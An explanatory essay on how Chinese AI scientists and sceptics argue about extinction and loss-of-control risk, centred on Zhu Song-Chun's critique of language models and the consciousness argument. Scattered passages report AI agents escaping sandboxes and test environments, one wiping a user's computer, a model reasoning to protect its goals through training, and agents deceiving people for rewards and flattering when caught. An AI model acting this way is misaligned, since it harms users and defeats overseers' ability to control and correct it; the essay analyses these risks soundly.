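# Chinese AI scientists who doubt extinction and loss-of-control risk

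## What do Chinese AI scientists disagree about?

AI researchers in China, like those elsewhere, disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Several of the country's best-known computer scientists publicly say it could. Other scientists reject that warning or play it down, as do some executives, officials and commentators. Some of these skeptics doubt the technology and others doubt the motives of the people issuing the warnings, though a person can have either doubt without the other.

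### What the words mean

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk, as the policy magazine China-US Focus defines it, also includes anything else that would permanently thwart humanity's long-term potential. An example would be a future in which everyone is alive but machines hold power permanently.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. Misuse is a different problem, because there the machine does what a malicious person wants. Signatories of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* name both. (IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.)

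In China the phrase "loss of control" can refer to risks of different severity. According to an official AI safety framework from September 2024, it is not possible to rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Western safety researchers use the phrase in a similar sense. In May 2026 China's internet regulator issued joint guidelines on agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their environment. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities, so the phrase there seems to mean something closer to a serious malfunction.

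Zhang Bo, who helped to found AI research in China and is dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has used the phrase in yet another way. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* quotes a 2022 speech in which he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots rivalled human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about how hard neural networks are to control. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of a speech that President Xi Jinping gave in July 2026, points to an essay in the Communist Party's top theory journal that uses human control to include preserving human judgement and power generally. An official or scientist who says that AI must stay under human control may therefore not be thinking of machines taking over.

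Much of the current argument is about whether large language models can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, while superintelligence surpasses them in every kind of thinking. Developers train large language models, the basis of today's chatbots and agents, on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

Zeng Yi, one of the scientists who warn of these risks, uses consciousness to distinguish superintelligence from AGI. In an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he describes AGI as an information-processing tool at or near the human level, and superintelligence as a life-like entity with its own consciousness, which would be hard to understand and therefore hard to control. Many researchers would leave consciousness out of the definition. The difference matters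 because someone who thinks machines can never be conscious may conclude from a definition like Zeng's that superintelligence and its dangers are impossible. That doesn't follow if the definition leaves consciousness out, because a machine could outthink people and pursue the wrong goal without being conscious.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"), can mean human-level AI or merely AI that is good at many things. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published an English translation of Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview with the head of the Beijing Institute for General AI. The translator rendered the term as "general purpose AI" because, according to a note, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI.

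Two analysts at the same centre, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, think there is no real issue here. They told Kuo, in *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation*, that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. They also said that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English.

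Both sides may be right, since two terms can have the same dictionary definition while speakers use them to mean different things. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that people within a single Chinese company often don't share a definition. This ambiguity affects how to read a 2023 statement by the Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, which called for attention to the development of 通用人工智能 and for precautions against risk. Jiang and Feng's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the term as AGI. If the Politburo meant the term narrowly, it was putting human-level AI on the national agenda, but if it meant the term broadly, it was only acknowledging systems like ChatGPT.

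### The scientists who warn, and where they work

Andrew Yao (Yao Qizhi) is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He was born in Shanghai, moved to the United States in 1967, and returned in 2004 to join Tsinghua University in Beijing (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He co-founded the IDAIS meetings in 2023. In June 2025 he warned that large models will deceive people once they are intelligent enough, and called for attention to "existential risks". These remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. In July 2025 he was more guarded, telling Jin that several experts had argued that AI may become smarter than humans and hard to control.

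Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and holds a chair at Renmin University, is blunter. As late as November 2025, Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* (2025) listed him at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. He signed both of the best-known open letters of 2023, one calling for a pause in giant AI experiments and the other a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In July 2026 he told a forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction has always existed. The news site 观察者网 (2026) used the remark as its headline, *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在*.

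Huang Tiejun is a professor at Peking University and chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a state-backed nonprofit founded in 2018 that was among the first in China to develop large language models. He wrote about machines surpassing the human brain as early as 2015, and he signed the 2023 pause letter. But Logogram reports that he has also described AGI as a guardian and expander of human civilisation, and that by mid-2025 he preferred building stronger defences to slowing the technology.

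Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, another state-backed institution. He previously spent more than a decade at IBM and led AI at the online retailer JD.com. He is known for the "AI-45° Law", the proposal that safety should advance as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He is the mildest of the four. He has spoken about the risks of superintelligence, but he usually complains that safety research lags behind, which is a much weaker claim than a forecast of catastrophe.

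Tsinghua and Peking universities are the two leading academic centres of Chinese AI. The Beijing Institute for General AI, which Zhu heads, is separate from Huang's Beijing Academy of AI, despite the similar names. The China Computer Federation is the country's main professional society for computer scientists. Scientists, companies and officials make many of their public statements about AI at the World AI Conference, held in Shanghai each July. Xi gave the keynote there in 2026 and said AI should always remain under human control.

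### Five claims that pass for dismissal

A risk sceptic publicly rejects or plays down extinction or loss-of-control risk. A capability sceptic doubts that present methods lead to general intelligence, but may hold any view about the danger. This distinction is too coarse for the Chinese debate, where at least five different claims can sound like reassurance about the risk.

1. Superhuman AI is impossible. If true, this would end the argument about superintelligence, so it needs a limit that binds machines and spares people. Most talk of limits is about something else. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, as 胡 (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, reported, Yao said that AI is at bottom still a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer). It therefore cannot solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop.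 But nobody knows a human method for doing that either, and a machine could share the limit and still outperform people at everything they can do. Yao drew no comfort from it. He said that knowing such boundaries matters for keeping AI safe and controllable.

2. Present systems are far from it. This is a claim about timing, and it can go out of date quickly. Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the kind of risk that American developers were debating, and suggested that Chinese firms might need to speed up in order to "feel the risks" too. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes him in a column critical of racing. Xu's remark is hardly a denial of danger. If anything it assumes that the danger arrives with the capability. Nor does distance from superintelligence rule out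 smaller failures of control: in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, as The Straits Times reported.

3. Machines will remain tools. People say this both as a prediction and as a demand, and the two point in opposite directions. Zeng said in July 2026 that AI ought to be a tool that assists people and never takes decisions for them. He said so because he fears what happens otherwise. A sceptic who predicts that machines will stay tools has no such fear.

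4. The warnings serve someone's interest. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back, Thorbecke writes. An essay from Tsinghua CISS, the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a subtler case: American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" casts the big American companies as the source of the danger and also as indispensable partners in controlling it. That may well be so. It is a claim about the speakers, though, and leaves the danger where it was. Firms that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, and houses still burn down.

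5. The risk is real but less urgent than other things. This one concedes the danger and argues about its rank. In the development-first view, building and applying AI should take priority over guarding against distant catastrophe. Other people put present harms first. Zhang Bo was calling algorithmic bias and deepfakes an immediate worry before ChatGPT came out, yet he has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them. Having a stake in development doesn't settle a person's view of the risk either. Robin Li, chief executive of the search and AI company Baidu, cautioned in 2023 against losing control of advanced AI, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* recorded.

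A scientist can deny that current AI is intelligent and still warn of human extinction, as Zeng did in a speech to the United Nations Security Council in July 2023. He said that current AI systems, including generative ones, only seem intelligent. Because they process information without real understanding, "they are not truly intelligent", according to his text, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). In the same speech he warned of human extinction in both the short and the long term. His short-term reason, according to the meeting summary in the United Nations' *Artificial Intelligence*, was that people have found no way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses. His long-term reason, which MIRI quotes, was that nobody has given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humankind.

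Zeng held that present AI systems fall well short of real intelligence, but he rejected the idea that this makes AI safe. He argued that because these systems understand nothing, people cannot trust them as responsible agents that help to make decisions.

### Who counts as a Chinese scientist

This section covers disagreement among researchers who work in China, regardless of their citizenship or where they trained. That includes Yao, despite his 37 years in America, but not Eric Xing, a Chinese-born machine learning researcher who has made his career in the United States and Abu Dhabi. Xing's opinions are evidence about the views of the international research community and of people who left China to work elsewhere.

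This is mainly about the conditions under which people speak, and has little to do with identity. Logogram calls the question of whether a researcher of Chinese origin in San Francisco is "Western" somewhat meaningless. Scientists in China generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, and prominent ones may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. When the leadership has not settled on a view, scientists have considerable freedom, so what they say is some indication of what they think. Logogram doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners, since most of those it gathered were in Chinese and many came from speeches to purely domestic audiences. A researcher in Abu Dhabi answers to different funders and a different government, so their doubts cannot show that doubt is common in Beijing.

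Profession also matters. Xu and Li run companies, and Xue Lan is a scholar of public policy. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (Tsinghua I-AIIG, 2026) reports that Xue joined Zeng on Capitol Hill in April 2026 to warn that advanced AI could become uncontrollable. People like these show which arguments are circulating in China, and the government listens to some of them, but their views can't be taken as those of the scientists. Most AI researchers in China, like most elsewhere, have probably never made a public statement about extinction, and their silence doesn't put them in either camp.

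## Are language models too limited to be dangerous?

Song-Chun Zhu (朱松纯) has been one of China's most persistent critics of large language models since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. He taught AI, mainly computer vision, at American universities for many years, and now heads both the Beijing Institute for General AI and Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He argues that developers will never reach AGI by making language models bigger. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that warnings like Yao's and Zeng's are premature, and Zhu doesn't seem to have concluded that they are.

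### Zhu's case against language models

Zhu compares a language model to a brain in a vat, a philosophers' thought experiment in which a brain is kept alive in a tank and fed signals but never touches the things the signals are about. He thinks a language model has learned how words go with other words but has no link from the words to the world. It can describe a falling cup without having dropped one. He and two colleagues put the phrase "brain in a vat" in the title of a 2023 paper, and he used it again in a 2025 book.

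In another well-known comparison, from early 2024, he likened building language models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. The climber gets closer to the moon with every step but can never reach it by climbing.

Both images rest on a claim about architecture, meaning the way a mind or program organises what it takes in and what it does. In a July 2026 interview with Tencent Technology, *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, Zhu said that different animals have different cognitive architectures, and that no amount of data or training takes an animal beyond the limits of its architecture. He thinks the same holds for language models. Many developers rely on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve predictably as they get more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Zhu objects to treating that pattern as a guarantee of AGI. He compares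 scaling to giving a student stacks of exam papers in advance, so that the student does well in the exam without having learned to think.

According to Zhu, language models also lack a stable picture of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, goals of their own and a sense of what matters. In earlier remarks he said that they were impossible to interpret, might leak data, and lacked "causal and mathematical reasoning capabilities" (quoted in Hannas, Chang and colleagues, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, 2025). The claim about mathematical reasoning now looks wrong.

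Zhu grants that language models have improved at conversation and at using tools, and that they help people write text and code. But he argues that investors and companies wrongly take this as a sign that AGI is near, partly because of a story that suits American capital and politics.

### What Zhu wants to build instead

Zhu has a demanding definition of AGI. In January 2025 he told Yuan that such a system must be able to take on an unlimited range of tasks instead of a fixed list, find tasks for itself, and act from its own values instead of being driven by data. For finding tasks he used 眼里有活儿, an everyday Chinese expression for someone who sees what needs doing without being told. In July 2026 he repeated these three criteria and added that AGI needs physical common sense and an understanding of other people, and that its behaviour must be aligned with human values and social norms.

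That last condition affects what he means when he denies that language models are AGI. A system could match people across most mental tasks, the usual meaning of AGI, and still fail Zhu's test because it waited for instructions or had bad values. His denial therefore doesn't rule out a highly capable system with terrible values.

Zhu also uses "AGI" more for a kind of machine than for a level of ability. In remarks that Geopolitechs published, he called his own creation, Tongtong, the first AGI agent, though his team puts some of Tongtong's abilities at the level of a child of five or six. By his usage, a machine comparable to a six-year-old can therefore count as AGI, even though a system that surpasses every living mathematician does not.

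Tongtong is built on a framework that Zhu calls CUV. C is the cognitive architecture, which organises information and decisions. U covers the agent's abilities, such as perceiving, speaking, moving and learning. Zhu describes it as a capability or potential function, although Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) expands the letter as "utility". V is the value function, which selects the agent's goals and directs its behaviour.

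Tongtong lives in a simulated world, which makes it easy to picture how the parts would work together. Suppose, to invent a case, that someone has spilled milk on the floor of its simulated kitchen. A chatbot would do nothing until somebody typed a request. A CUV agent would go through something like these steps:

1. Its perception, part of U, registers the milk and a small boy walking towards it.
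2. C combines these into a picture of the situation and predicts that the boy may slip.
3. V rates a hurt child as much worse than an interrupted game, so the agent acquires a goal that nobody gave it, which is to get the floor dry.
4. C works out a plan: stop the boy, fetch a cloth, wipe the floor.
5. The agent uses its abilities to carry out the plan, watches what happens, and changes the plan if there is no cloth in the cupboard.

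Zhu's slogan for this approach is "small data, big tasks". Language models take the opposite approach, since they are trained on trillions of fragments of text to do one narrow task.

Tongtong's world began as a tabletop with a few toys, where the agent learned to pick things up and stack them. Zhu's team next gave it a room to move about in, and later a three-bedroom apartment with simulated parents, grandparents and a younger brother. The team then added a kindergarten and a small town, where one of the agent's tasks was to work out who was responsible for an incident involving a cat. The team tests Tongtong's progress in both abilities and values with the Tong Test, which Zhu modelled on the developmental tests that doctors use for infants.

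By August 2026 the same architecture was running in a physical robot. *通小宇”“通像”亮相 通用智能体从虚拟仿真走入真实世界* (韩, 2026) described the robot giving a slide presentation at a robotics conference in Beijing, taking questions whenever the audience interrupted, and then resuming where it had left off. Its developers stress that it watches its surroundings and decides for itself what to do. This is a modest feat of autonomy, and Tongtong still had no commercial use when Zhu spoke in July.

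Zhu also has a stake in the outcome. *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构* (王, 2026) reports that a chip company he initiated raised several hundred million yuan in November 2026, some of it from the institute he heads. The company advertises a "native AGI architecture". Zhu has complained that most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds, and he is now open to the same suspicion. But the companies that have bet on language models have far more money at stake, so motives don't show much about who is right.

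### How widely Chinese scientists share the doubts

Many senior Chinese scientists agree with at least part of Zhu's critique. Hannas and colleagues collected statements by leading figures at China's top AI institutes and found a high degree of scepticism that language models alone could reach general AI.

Some of these scientists think that AI needs a body to reach human level. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who founded the AI company Zhipu and has designed several language models, is one of them. He also thinks that there is still a lot of room for scaling, which makes him a much milder critic than Zhu. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, says that language models use computing power inefficiently and don't truly understand the physical world. He wants to combine them with models built on physical principles.

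Xu Bo and Pu Muming, who direct institutes at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, point out that artificial neural networks grow by adding more of the same units, while a brain has many types of neuron, selective connections and specialised regions. They want to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard training method, with learning rules closer to biology.

Zheng Qinghua, the president of Tongji University, says that language models need too much data and computing power, lose old knowledge when they learn new things, reason poorly, and can't recognize their own errors or identify the causes. Shen Xiangyang, a former senior executive at Microsoft, goes further and endorses the view that ChatGPT's technical route can't lead to real intelligence, however far it develops.

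Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi also doubt language models, but both still warn about the dangers of advanced AI. Huang says that language models draw their abilities from "static" data, and that a general AI would also need to take in information from several senses in real time. Zeng is building an alternative system out of networks that imitate the electrical spikes of neurons.

The study by Hannas and colleagues shows that some high-ranking people hold these opinions, but it can't show how common the opinions are, because the researchers chose people for their rank and describe no sampling method. They also looked for academic papers from 2021 onwards, with mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both language models and general AI. They found 35 in a large database and another 43 through a web search. They dropped 15 as off topic, reviewed the other 63, and listed 24 as examples of Chinese research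 on the problems of language models. Zhu is an author of at least six of the 24, and Beijing institutions make up 76 percent of the Chinese affiliations. One paper is about the opportunities ChatGPT creates for economics. Several, judging by their titles, try to improve language models, for instance by making fine-tuning more efficient, which doesn't imply that the researchers consider the technology a dead end.

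Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, goes further, claiming that scepticism about language models is the prevailing consensus among Chinese experts. Fu's evidence is a survey from March 2023, and Fu concedes in a note that it came out before China's first AI chatbot and that some experts may have changed their minds.

Fu also quotes Mei Hong (梅宏), who teaches at Peking University and used to head the China Computer Federation. Mei complains that people exaggerate isolated successes, generalise from them without regard to context, and end up promising too much. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, similarly said in 2025 that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real production tools. Both remarks are about hype, and Mei's doesn't show whether he thinks AI will one day escape control.

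Fu's idea of an AI sceptic is very broad. It includes Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist who objects to every province building its own AI industry, and Cai Fang, an economist who worries about jobs. It also includes Yao and Zeng, because they warn of existential risks and of machines that surpass people. A count of "Chinese AI sceptics" in this sense would therefore include both people who think AI will do too little and people who fear it will do too much.

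### What the systems could do by late 2026

Many of the statements in these collections date from 2023 and 2024, and the technology has advanced a great deal since. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the American company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

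Whatever goes on inside it, Claude settled a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years. This refutes the part of the critique that says systems built on language models lack mathematical reasoning. The comparison with exam papers also fails here, because Claude could not have seen the answer to a question that nobody had answered. Hannas and colleagues had sided with the critics on this point, writing in January 2025 that there was no theoretical basis for expecting reasoning to emerge from better prediction of the next word, and that newer techniques had not supplied the missing "reasoning engine".

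A critic might reply that Claude is no longer a pure predictor of text. Developers also train such models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and connect them to tools. This is a fair defence of the original claim about text prediction, but it makes the claim much less reassuring, because the systems that worry people also have this training and these tools.

The proof counts less against Zhu's central thesis. A human chose the problem, and Alpöge steered the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The proof is no evidence that Claude can find its own tasks, or that it would know what to do about spilled milk. Zhu could call the proof a great achievement and still say that it brings general intelligence no closer.

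He could also point to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which the research group Epoch AI published in the same month. Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

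Zhu has long complained that people mistake high test scores for general intelligence, and he would expect a gap between benchmarks and real work. However, two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In late 2026, these systems seem superb at tasks where a computer can check the answer and mediocre, though far from hopeless, at tasks that call for judgement.

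### From "not general" to "not dangerous"

Zhu does not seem to have said publicly whether AI could kill everyone or escape human control. He comes closest in a September 2023 article, "Will the Rapid Development of Artificial Intelligence Definitely Pose a Threat?". In the passages that Hannas and colleagues quote, he attributes people's fear of AI to distrust of large models, and says that trust depends on a system's abilities and on whether people recognise its values as their own. That suggests he thinks the threat is avoidable, which is compatible with taking it seriously. He introduced the published text of his July 2026 speech, 朱 (2026), *朱松纯两万字演讲*, with people's anxieties about AI, and named three: being replaced, being pushed to the margins and losing a sense of purpose. On this evidence, Zhu is a capability sceptic, but it would be wrong to call him a risk sceptic as well.

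Other people may still use his argument for reassurance. To conclude from "language models will never be AGI" that there is no danger, they would also have to assume that only AGI could be dangerous and that nobody will build AGI in some other way.

Zhu can't accept the second addition, since building AGI in another way is his life's work, and neither can most of the critics whom Hannas and colleagues quote. These critics favor embodied AI, brain-like networks or hybrid systems because they expect these to succeed where text alone fails. Hannas and colleagues wrote their study partly to warn Washington that China might reach AGI first by one of these routes. If the critics are right about language models, the danger may come later or from another laboratory, but they have given no reason to think it won't come.

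The claim that only AGI could be dangerous is weak too. How dangerous an AI is depends on which things it does well, and the things it does badly may not limit the harm it can do. An AI that couldn't look after a toddler might be excellent at finding security holes in software. Breaking into a computer also resembles proving a theorem, because the system can quickly find out whether an attempt has worked and keep trying until one does. *盖茨、奥尔特曼、马斯克，为何都在担忧这件事* (何, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, whether or not they counted as AGI, got out of a closed test environment in July 2026 and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

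A better argument for the sceptics is that to take power from humanity and keep it, a machine would have to plan over months, handle physical equipment, cope with surprises and outwit opponents who were adapting to it. Much of that is open-ended work, the kind on which Epoch found the models disappointing. This is a decent reason to think that the public models of late 2026 could not have disempowered humanity on their own. But the argument applies only to those models, and someone would have to check it again with every new release. It also doesn't rule out smaller losses of control, or a future in which people hand over power without resisting.

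Zhang Bo's critique of current AI sounds much like Zhu's, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He sees the limits of these systems as a source of danger, because people already rely on them. Zhang divides the history of AI into generations. The expert systems of the first generation followed rules written by people, and were rigid and could do little. The second generation learns from data, but Zhang thinks it lacks robustness, controllability and explainability, meaning that such systems break unexpectedly, nobody can reliably steer them, and nobody can say why they do what they do. He hopes for a third generation that combines knowledge with data.

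Zhang does not expect progress to remove the problem. According to Logogram, he has said that people who want intelligent machines can't make them obey completely and will have to allow them some freedom and initiative. He has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram takes this phrase to mean something like having long-term goals, understanding one's own situation and planning strategically, in which case the warning doesn't depend on whether machines can have feelings.

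Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells safeguards for AI systems, so he has some incentive to stress AI's faults. But in 2022 he dismissed the idea that people would misuse AI to create weapons. His example shows that a scientist can find language models badly flawed, expect something better to replace them, and worry about both the current models and their successors.

### Would a machine with its own goals be safer?

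Zhang's remarks about freedom and initiative apply directly to Zhu's project. People who worry about loss of control usually fear that a capable system will pursue goals that people didn't give it and can't change. Zhu holds that a system must set its own goals to count as AGI. Chatbots start from somebody's request, but his team designed Tongtong to act on an internal value system without waiting for one. So if that fear is sound, a successful version of Zhu's machine looks like a central example of the danger.

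Zhu's answer is that the values will be built in. He argued in the 2023 article that people trust each other mainly because they share values, and that trust in machines should have the same basis. In the CUV framework, V is therefore meant both to drive the agent to explore and learn and to keep its actions acceptable to the people around it. The Tong Test is supposed to check the result by grading values in five categories, from elementary concern for oneself through two levels of social value to the values of a group. Zhu told Yuan that this sort of testing offers a way to address safety problems before they arise.

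This view has some merit. Developers of language models mostly work in the opposite order, training a model on a vast amount of text and then correcting its bad answers with human feedback. Hannas and colleagues doubt that such corrections will carry over to new situations, citing a study in which the same model answered the same ethical dilemma differently depending on the language of the question. A system with a separate part for values might be easier to inspect, and engineers might be able to find and repair a bad value without retraining the rest.

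Someone still has to get the values right, and Chinese researchers who have tried to work out how have found it difficult. Logogram describes a 2021 paper by Huang Tiejun and six co-authors on guarding against the risks of AGI. They suggested evolutionary algorithms, which produce many variants and keep the best, as a feasible way to give a machine human values. A paragraph later, they called recreating the human value system this way extremely difficult and concluded that only copying an entire brain would work.

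It also matters whose values the AI would have. Hannas and colleagues think Zhu's design appeals to China's leaders because an AI with the Party's values would stay within bounds that suit them. Many people would find such an AI alarming even if it never disobeyed.

Zhu also says that C, U and V have to evolve together. If an agent's values change as it grows, then a test at one stage is only limited evidence about the next. Tongtong may behave well at the level of a six-year-old in a simulated town, but a child's behaviour at six is weak evidence of how they will behave at sixteen, and a machine might change a good deal more. A more capable agent might also recognise a test of its values and give the answers its examiners wanted. Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people applies to agents with a value function as much as to chatbots.

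Giving an AI system good values does not ensure that people can control it. Relying on built-in values assumes that people will never need to stop or correct the system. If they do need to, the agent has been designed to act on its own judgement of what should be done, and it may judge that changing its values would be a mistake. Zhu's approach would need a way to make the agent accept correction even when its values give it reason to resist.

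## Will machines always remain tools?

Zhu wants to build a machine that chooses its own goals, which raises the question of how anyone would stop it. Some people think this problem can never arise, because a machine is an instrument and has only the purposes people give it.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, Yuan Wei (2021) makes a Marxist argument that AI's benefits and risks both come from how people apply it. This depends in the end on the mode of production, which roughly means who owns the means of making things and how they organise the work. On this account, the mode of production determines whether AI will serve society or endanger it, and any AI catastrophe would be harm that people caused one another.

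This argument has considerable merit. Companies that race each other to sell agents will probably test them less, and a different economy might produce different machines. But the argument depends on the premise that all of the risk comes from how machines are applied, which is the point in dispute. If an agent does something nobody applied it to do, part of the risk comes from the agent.

An opinion piece in China Daily (January 2026) makes the point more bluntly, accusing "AI doomers" of seeing sinister agency in a program that merely does what its makers programmed it to do. This is misleading about how developers make these systems. Programmers write the rules that ordinary software follows, but for a language model they write a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers that nobody picked and nobody fully understands. Even ordinary software can do exactly what its programmers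 wrote and still not do what they intended, because programmers make mistakes.

李 (2026), in *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界*, reports a small example that Xu Ke, a Tsinghua professor, gave at China's national computer congress that autumn. Xu said that one of his students had asked an agent to reproduce a security flaw inside a sandbox, but the agent tried it on the student's own work computer instead and wiped all the data. Nobody involved had told it to do that or meant any harm.

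### Does danger require consciousness?

Many people who call AI a tool mean that it has no mind. In April 2023 the newspaper National Business Daily asked several Chinese academics about the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They reportedly replied that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, only did what people told it to do and was nowhere near self-awareness, which they considered the threshold that mattered. One of them likened the human level of intelligence to the speed of light, a limit that no computer could pass. That comparison needs a reason why the limit should be exactly at the human level. Other Chinese respondents were more worried that spring. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023) reported that about nine in ten wanted mandatory ethics, safety and governance rules for every large model that serves the public.

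The clearest statement of the consciousness argument is older. In 2017 an engineer asked the scholar Yu Hai about a prediction by the historian Yuval Noah Harari that inorganic beings would eventually replace organic humans. Yu's answer, which the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报 (2017) printed, amounts to this:

1. Machines could bring the human era to an end only if they were conscious.
2. Machines have intelligence but no consciousness, as Harari himself accepts.
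3. So the prediction that machines will end the human era has no basis.

Yu added that a machine may learn what people like but can't grasp why they are glad or angry, or why they love *Hamlet* or *Dream of the Red Chamber*.

Even if he is right about machines and *Hamlet*, it is hard to see why something would have to be conscious to end the human era. The plague bacterium killed about a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century without being aware of anything. To do large-scale harm, an AI would need the capability and a wrong goal. "Goal" here means an outcome that the system's behaviour steers towards. A chess program has the goal of checkmate in this sense, though nobody thinks it wants to win.

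Yu partly conceded this. He thought that algorithms might well be able to manage most ordinary people, whose habits are fairly mechanical, but never the few creative people who write the algorithms. He also said that nobody could foresee whether it would become technically possible to give a machine a human "heart". His final reason for optimism was that the people who build AI would refuse to let it wipe them out, since human survival was at stake. This is a hope about human restraint, so Zeng Yi could share it while campaigning for a pause.

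The argument is stronger if "self-awareness" means something practical, such as the ability to understand one's own situation and plan around it. A machine without that ability probably couldn't take power from people and keep it. But experiments can test for self-awareness in this sense, and the answer may differ between models. In October 2026 the safety lab Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, about a model from Tang Jie's company, Zhipu. Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted.

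This finding is modest, because the behaviour was only occasional, the goals seem to have been benign, and a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts as it does. Apollo worries that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals, which would be a problem whether or not GLM-5.3 feels anything.

The consciousness argument seems to rely on mixing two meanings of the word, inner experience and a practical understanding of one's own situation. Machines may well lack inner experience, but they could be dangerous without it. They would probably need some practical understanding of their situation to take over, and they have begun to show traces of it.

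Chinese researchers have made similar points. *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* (2021), which Huang Tiejun wrote with six co-authors, including Liu, Zhang and Duan, traces the dangers of AGI to three sources: models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that people can't control. The first two could cause a disaster even if the system had no consciousness. The paper also proposes assessing a future AGI by its capability, motives and behaviour.

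Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2025) likewise defines loss of control without mentioning awareness, and its definition would cover a driverless train with failed brakes.

The pause letter that the academics were commenting on didn't depend on machine consciousness either. According to *What Should We Really Worry About Facing Large AI Models?* (Zhang, 2023), the letter's first concern was that companies were racing to build AI that even its creators can't "understand, predict, or reliably control". Zeng told 沈 (2023) that he had signed it because generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks, and because companies were all rushing into large models while hardly any of them talked about how to prevent harm. He doubted that a six-month pause would be long enough to prepare, but thought it better than nothing.

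### Agents that cheat and break out

*偷改权限、删记录……中外AI专家* (文汇报, 2026) reports that Chinese and foreign scientists at the World AI Conference in July 2026 discussed real cases of agents deceiving people to gain rewards. When caught, the agents apologize and say the person is completely right. An agent can cheat because training rewarded cheating, without secretly hating its users.

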